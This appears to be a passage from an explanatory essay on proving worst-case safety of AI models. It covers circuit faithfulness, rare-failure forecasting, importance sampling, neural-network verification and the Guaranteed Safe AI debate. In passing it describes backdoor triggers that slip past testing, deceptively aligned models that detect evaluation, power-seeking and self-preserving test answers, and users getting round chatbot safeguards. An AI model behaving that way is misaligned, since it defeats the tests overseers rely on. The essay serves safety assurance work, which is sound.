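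Six of the ten worst pairs for this circuit involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the inputs by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, which gives the idea some support. But the other four pairs, including the worst, involve a basketball, and five of the ten share one corrupted sentence, so these are hardly ten separate failures. The dataset contains only eight objects, and it is unknown how the circuit would do on others.

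The docstring circuit shows a similar pattern. Seven of the circuit's ten worst pairs contain the same corrupted function, and in all seven the circuit's top prediction is "file", a parameter of the corrupted function but not of the original.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. In all ten of its worst pairs under free pairing, its first choice matched the full model's. Its largest divergences occur when the original sentence has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted one has a year ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them. An engineer could have predicted this pattern, which makes the circuit a better candidate for a worst-case claim than it appears from its numbers alone.

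One could object that free pairing makes the test unfairly hard, because it scrambles places and objects as well as names, and nobody claimed that the circuit carries information about places or objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that in Wang's account the mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. They add that the corrupted sentences still follow the same narrow template.

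The reply has some force, but the objection seems right about the averages. The mean divergence of 5.15 under free pairing indicates that the circuit does badly on typical pairs, and strict pairing lowers the mean to 0.59. But the circuit still does badly in the worst case under strict pairing, where the maximum of 8.83 lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, compared with fewer than 6 under free pairing. Strict pairing, the gentler test, is therefore the better example of a good average that conceals bad failures. In each of the ten worst strict pairs listed, the circuit's first choice is the giver's own name, as if Jacob had given a necklace to Jacob. Seven of the ten involve a kiss or a necklace, so the romantic pattern appears here too. The greater-than circuit's worst divergence, 0.60, is about the same as this circuit's average under strict pairing.

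Even these maximums come only from inputs that Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled at random. An adversary searching for bad inputs would probably find worse ones.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar data

All of those inputs came from the templates researchers had used to find the circuits. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the inputs change. They trained small networks on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the networks had to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which they did by comparing lists of numbers attached to each position.

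Researchers often make such lists easier to read by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues ran the network with the simplified lists in place of the real ones. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified version needed only four directions to make the same prediction as the original almost every time. On new patterns, the original network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A researcher who relied on the simplified version would have wrongly concluded that the network could not handle new patterns.

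Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with another simplification, which forced the network to attend only to the most relevant bracket. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the simplified version slightly more so. Because the errors can go either way, a safety team cannot correct for them by adding a margin.

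They offer a plausible explanation for the first kind of error. A method that keeps the directions with the most variation will discard a feature that varies little in the sample, even if the model relies on it for inputs outside the sample. Sampling more widely might help, but some important features may be weakly represented in any sample.

The results were more mixed in networks trained to predict computer code. Simplified versions that worked on Java were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but did no worse on Java with deeper nesting. The largest gap involved a component that seems to copy names from earlier in the program. After simplification, the model's predictions of repeated words matched the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java, but as little as 61 per cent of the time on the other languages. These networks were all small, and it is unclear how large the gaps would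 be in a modern language model.

The choice of inputs also affects which circuit a search finds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model has to copy an earlier sequence. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They ran an automatic search three times for each group in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were systematically larger than those for common words, so a researcher might well have inferred that the models process rare words differently.

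Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models used different mechanisms for different bands. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They call this apparent difference between circuits "phantom specialization". The probable cause is redundancy, since a search that removes connections one by one keeps only some of several that would work equally well. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

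This is mildly reassuring, because a change in the circuit need not mean that a new mechanism has appeared. It also weakens any argument based on what a circuit leaves out, because if several different circuits fit the same behaviour, a component missing from the published one can still contribute to that behaviour. The result also depends on how researchers run the test. Many keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected, and this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

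### The rule of three

Suppose that testers avoid all these problems. They sample from the right distribution, run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

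p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can use the *rule of three* to state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above this limit, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

The rule of three applies to explanations as well as to behaviour. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples they would need to bound a percentile of a circuit's divergence. The largest of 59 independent samples has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. The rule of three gives almost the same number, 60 (3/0.05). But this bounds the divergence on only 95 inputs out of 100, not on the other five.

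For a target of one failure in a billion, testers need about three billion trials without a failure. The million clean answers in the earlier audit example show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures a day. If testers see one failure in n trials, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 billion trials in all.

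A large developer could afford to test three billion answers to short questions. If each answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate and grade, the total is three million dollars. But a grader that raises a false alarm once in a million answers would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. The cost becomes prohibitive when each trial lasts an hour, as it might for an AI agent doing office work.

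*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined this problem for failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, roughly the limit for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 34 years.

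Butler and Finelli also considered running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in ten billion hours. However, nobody can demonstrate independence without observing joint failures, which are as rare as the event in question. An AI developer who multiplied together the miss rates of two transparency tools would face the same difficulty, because two probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same things.

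The best-known application is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, began with the death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are at least as safe. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Testing becomes more manageable when testers can measure something more common than the disaster itself. Injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, so the first test would take only about four million miles if it were done for injuries instead.

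### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, and trials in tests of language models often are not independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model, about 100 per prompt. If all 9,000 were safe, the rule would seem to limit the failure rate to one in 3,000. That limit is reasonable for more answers to the same 90 prompts. For new prompts, the sample contains only 90 independent cases, so the testers could not rule out that one prompt in 30 reliably causes a failure. The paper predicts the number of incidents by multiplying each model's failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation for different definitions of failure because the prediction depends on the definition.

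For the test results to hold, the input distribution and the model also have to stay the same. A developer who finds a failure will usually retrain the model, which produces new weights that have not passed any tests.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini analysed the common argument that testers rarely begin in complete ignorance, so other evidence should reduce the number of trials they need. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with test results. If someone initially considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, they should put the chance of a further s hours without a failure at t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. By the same reasoning, a model that has passed a million trials has about a 0.1 per cent chance of handling the next billion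 queries without a failure.

Stronger prior evidence helps only in some cases. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure, for reasons unrelated to testing, that a system fails at most once in a billion trials, and thinks that if this is wrong, the rate is one in 10,000. After 50,000 clean trials, the probability of the bad rate falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the alternative is one in a million, the same trials lower its probability only to about 9.6 per cent. 50,000 trials are too few to reliably detect a rate that low, so the engineer's confidence still comes almost entirely from the prior evidence.

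Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence for software, such as good development practice or the record of earlier products, could justify such confidence. This evidence is probably weaker for neural networks, because nobody designs the steps they follow and earlier models have a long record of surprising failures. The missing evidence might come from a proof, or from estimates based on a network's weights and activations.

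### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also learn more from each trial than whether the model passed or failed, since a model that gave a safe answer may have come close to giving an unsafe one. They can measure how close it came because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures that have not yet happened. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred may both get a safe answer when tested. The largest elicitation probability among the queries grows with the number of queries, and the forecast depends on how quickly it grows.

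They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Then they draw on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution takes one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that it takes the form known as Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is a straight line:

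ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to larger n. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold, where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query. Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend continues, it falls to 4.5 at 10,000 queries, 3.4 at 100,000 and 2.5 at a million. The most dangerous query in a million would then produce the behaviour about 0.3 per cent of the time.

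To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and computed the probability that Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the researchers' method.

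If 72 per cent of the forecasts are within one order of magnitude and the average error is 1.7 orders, the remaining forecasts must be wrong by more than three orders on average. Forecasts with errors this large may be good enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but they would be a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

Jones and colleagues had better results when they predicted whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different developer instructions. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and the researchers note that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended use.

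Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence, because measuring the probability of all harmful answers takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure it with less. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful responses. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent of them got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

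Their method, *importance sampling*, uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse. The unsafe version produces harmful answers often, and each one counts in proportion to how likely the original model would have been to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer x with probability q(x) and the original gives it with probability p(x), the estimate from k answers is

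(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For example, suppose that 50 answers out of 500 are harmful, and each is 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimated probability of harm is then one in 100,000. With 500 ordinary answers and no failures, the rule of three could only have put the rate below 0.6 per cent.

Angell and colleagues report that their method gives estimates matching those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked this against 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request and left out requests for which none of the 10,000 was harmful. A sample of that size cannot measure rates much below one in 10,000, so the check doesn't cover the much smaller probabilities they also report, some below one in a billion.

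The method can also fail without warning. It relies on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harm as the original. If the original has some rare type of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, a few hundred samples will usually include no answers of that type, and the estimate will be too low. The estimates are still correct on average, but only because a very rare sample would produce an enormous overestimate.

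Other methods don't use the unsafe version. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, present a general framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probabilities. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper's experiments concern the readability of text from a small story-writing model, so the framework's value for safety testing has not yet been shown.

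Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. In one case, rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19 per cent, without changing what the request meant. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the next. They suggest measuring many queries and using the results to predict the worst case among new ones. This worked well when they divided 7,725 rewritten requests at random and used 30 per cent to predict the worst case among the rest. But the test was easy, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and probably contained other versions of the same requests.

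### Where extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest that forecasting to billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 test queries, twice the largest range they checked, and the line is still fitted to only ten points. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this scarcity of data as a general feature of extreme value theory, since only a small part of any sample contains information about extremes. It also cites evidence that AI weather models do worse than physical models on record-breaking events, which are more extreme than anything in the AI models' training data.

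Jones and colleagues also assume that the queries a model receives in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They point out that real adversaries adapt to the model, which breaks this assumption. A jailbreak invented after the test may raise the elicitation probability of thousands of queries at once.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This might make extrapolation more reliable for the failures that the training covers. But because the forecast is part of the training objective, training could improve its fit on the test tasks without making the remaining failures easier to predict.

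Every method of this kind has the most trouble with failures that have no near misses. The forecasts work when dangerous queries differ from ordinary ones only in degree, because moderately risky queries then give some indication of the very risky ones. A backdoor may give no such indication. Suppose a model always does something catastrophic when a query contains a certain trigger, one query in a billion contains it, and the model otherwise behaves as if it had no backdoor. A test of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them is the same as it would be for a model with no backdoor.

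## Formal verification: proving a property for every input

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every input in a set at once, including a trigger that appears once in a billion queries. *Formal verification* of a neural network starts with the network M, a set S of inputs, and a *specification*, which states precisely what property the output should have. The task is either to prove that M(x) has the property for every x in S or to produce a *counterexample*, an input in S for which it doesn't.

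A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input or to find a counterexample. It is *sound* if every proof and counterexample it reports is correct, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reports one or the other. Neither quality implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, while one that tries a million inputs and reports a proof if none of them fails will always give an answer, but some of its proofs will be wrong. A worst-case guarantee requires soundness but not completeness, because an incomplete verifier only leaves some questions open.

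### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, that computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, a) is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose we want to prove that y is never below −0.5.

*Bound propagation* follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 and as high as 2 − 0 = 2. Because this range includes values below −0.5, it does not prove the property.

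The range is sound but too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated even though they depend on the same inputs. For y to be −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ was 1. This is impossible, since h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1.

*Case splitting* fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂. Both formulas give values between 0 and 2, which is the true range of y, so y is never below −0.5.

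A cheaper method lies between these two. For any a from −1 to 1, max(0, a) is at most (a + 1)/2, a straight line. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This is just enough to prove the property without any splitting. The same line could not prove that y is at least −0.4, although that is also true. The best current verifiers combine the two ideas by computing straight-line bounds first, splitting a unit into cases if the bounds are too loose, and recomputing the bounds in each case.

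### Why proofs become expensive

Only h₂ needed a split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. A ReLU is *undecided* if the number entering it is positive for some inputs in S and negative for others. If k units are undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly, but there may be too many combinations to check. Ten undecided units give at most 1,024 combinations, and 300 give at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

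*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. The problem is hard because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. A researcher can turn a formula with true-or-false variables into a network and a specification that have a counterexample exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such formulas, and computer scientists have looked for such a method since the 1970s without finding one.

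However, NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and many networks are much easier to verify. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced, exploits this. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a unit into cases only occasionally. Many units need neither step. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the algorithm to study robustness, Reluplex is sound and complete.

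Katz and colleagues tested their verification method, Reluplex, on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and the output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

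### What verifiers could handle by 2026

An annual competition has compared verifiers since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly answered 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track questions (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

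| Networks | Parameters | Property | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a model of the drone | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory fits the situation | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
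| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The overall figure of 94 per cent is harder to interpret. Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those questions the figure falls to 91 per cent. But several image benchmarks exclude questions that a simple method could answer, so their remaining questions are harder than typical ones.

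Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its units decided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner solved only 62 per cent of their questions. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had already cut the number of layers to two or three and simplified some operations to make verification possible at all.

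Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer questions, but there is reason to doubt this. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every question with a known counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" might well have received full marks. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained such networks to classify small photographs. One of them labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent of test images, the label was correct and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Another network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35 per cent would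 keep their correct label under those changes.

Language models are much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Angell and colleagues tested for harmful answers, is small by current standards, but it has 8 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as VGG-16 and over 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The aim is to certify that small changes to the model's numerical representation of the text don't change its next word.

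However, the bounds in this method include a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent of samples at one size of change, but checks showed that some certificates were false. Raising the multiplier to 2 eliminated the known errors and lowered the share certified to 40 per cent. The evidence that 2 is large enough is a test of 50 samples at each of three sizes of change, which found no false certificates. By the rule of three, 50 samples without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 6 per cent, so the evidence for the multiplier is average-case, although the method is supposed to give worst-case guarantees.

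### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, incurred 94 of these penalties. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, to expose tools that wrongly report a property as proven. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on that benchmark, and the competition's winner incurred one.

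Rounding causes a more basic problem, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail when the network runs. The organisers now run every submitted counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes their verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still get a different verdict on another system. One of their long-term goals is to require tools to produce proofs of their answers that a separate program could check.

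### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives up certainty to handle larger models. It builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the existing classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how far the image can change before this label does. Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and suppose that the original gives the most common label to noisy copies with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within a distance of

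R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the original classifier must assign each label at similar rates in both groups.

The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "cat", then p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. If σ is 0.25 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, R is about 0.69. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, as in the VGG-16 benchmark, that radius would allow every value to change by slightly less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", R would increase only to about 1.0.

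The result covers every image within distance R, including any that an attacker might choose, but it doesn't cover a trigger that changes the image by more than R. It holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so developers would have to deploy that classifier in place of the original. Each answer would then require many runs, and accuracy would probably fall somewhat.

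Smoothing requires only black-box access, so it works on models that are too large for a verifier. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can support a guarantee about a black-box system without further assumptions. Smoothing meets this requirement because the developer chose the noise and knows its distribution exactly. For text, developers would need another kind of random change, such as deleting words, and the guarantee would cover only edits of a matching kind.

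### The specification problem

A proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. For an image classifier, this can be a single line:

label(M(x′)) = label(M(x)) for every x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x

Even this differs from what people want, which is for images that look the same to get the same label. Rotating a photograph slightly barely affects how it looks but can change many pixels by more than ε, and the proof then doesn't cover the rotated version.

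The difference is larger for language. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant for tasks such as recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a machine, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. To write a specification, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. They took the smallest box containing all these points. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

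But somebody could phrase the question in a way that the designers did not generate, and that phrasing may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proof covers a classifier with 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers.

In another benchmark, the designers wanted to verify that a classifier of handwritten digits can handle slanted writing. Slanted writing is hard to describe in a formula, so they trained a second network to generate slanted digits and verified the two networks together. A proof covers everything the generator can produce within a given range, but it does not show that this output matches real handwriting.

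The competition's newer specification format can refer to several networks at once. If an explanation E is a network, a researcher could in principle use the format to state the universal claim about explanations, that E and M differ by at most ε on every input in S. The verifier would still have to handle both networks.

No one can yet write "this model never helps to cause a catastrophe" as a formal specification. The specification would have to define a catastrophe and what counts as helping to cause one, and describe what happens after the output leaves the computer. A property of the text alone would not be enough, because the same sentence from a language model might be harmless when one person reads it and dangerous when another does.

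### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to fill this gap. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A Guaranteed Safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. It should cover all the future effects that matter for safety, and where it cannot be exact it should err on the side of caution by including too many possibilities.
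- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It should encode how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally settle through collective deliberation.
- The *verifier* provides a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, but it doesn't have to be. The definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. If nobody is sure which world model is correct, the bound could take the form

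P(harm under w) ≤ δ for every world model w in a set W

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this level of assurance. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Tests also cannot easily rule out a deceptively aligned model that detects when it is being evaluated. The researchers draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

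They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. If no single specification is adequate, they suggest that developers could use several at once, or a probability distribution over specifications.

The drone benchmark from the competition is a small example of the approach. The specification requires the controller to steer the drone back towards a stable state from anywhere in a given region. The world model is a small neural network that imitates the drone's physics. Two verifiers solved all 80 problems in the benchmark. But each proof is about the imitation, so it may not apply to a real drone that behaves differently in a gust of wind.

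### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this difference between the model and the world rules out strong guarantees in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Developers of driverless cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

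He next objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Disinformation may be even harder to model, since a true statement can mislead out of context and nobody knows in advance whose mind to model.

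Even a perfect model would need accurate data about its starting point. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a stronger proposal than the one actually made. A narrower aim is to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that provably stops working outside a given area. Neither requires proving that arbitrary DNA is safe or simulating the human body.

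The reply seems right about feasibility, but the narrower guarantee is less useful. A specification can rule out every sequence close to one on a list of known pathogens, but it will not cover a new pathogen that resembles none of them, which is probably where a capable AI system would add the most danger. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a point similar to Dickson's, saying that the necessary biology is "wildly past the state of the art".

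Dickson also interprets the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a bound on the probability of harm. The bridge comparison supports this more modest reading, because engineers achieved a low failure rate without proving that no bridge would fall. But Dickson's main objection also applies to probabilistic bounds, because a bound derived from a wrong world model may be wrong too.

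The proposal addresses this by making the world model cautious, so that it includes everything that could really happen and more. The difficulty is the same as in the small network above, where interval arithmetic gave a range that included every true value of y but was too wide to prove the property. A world model that allows for every way people might use a chatbot's answer will include some in which harmless advice leads to disaster, and then no useful chatbot can pass. Splitting the example into two cases narrowed the range enough, but it is not clear what would similarly narrow a model of society.

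Proponents also disagree with critics about what to do in the meantime. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. To argue that such bounds are feasible, he gives what he calls a toy example, in which his group turned a network's learned method of addition into ordinary code and proved the code correct. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, but he thinks developers who built it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage only where governments enforced it.

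Dickson also claims that progress in AI is unlikely to help until it is too late. Some evidence from 2026 counts against this, at least for verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a verifier called vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. It came second in the competition, with 3,108 correct answers and no penalties. But Dickson's doubts are mainly about modelling the world, and the competition supplied every network and specification ready-made.

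## Turning an explanation of a model into a proof

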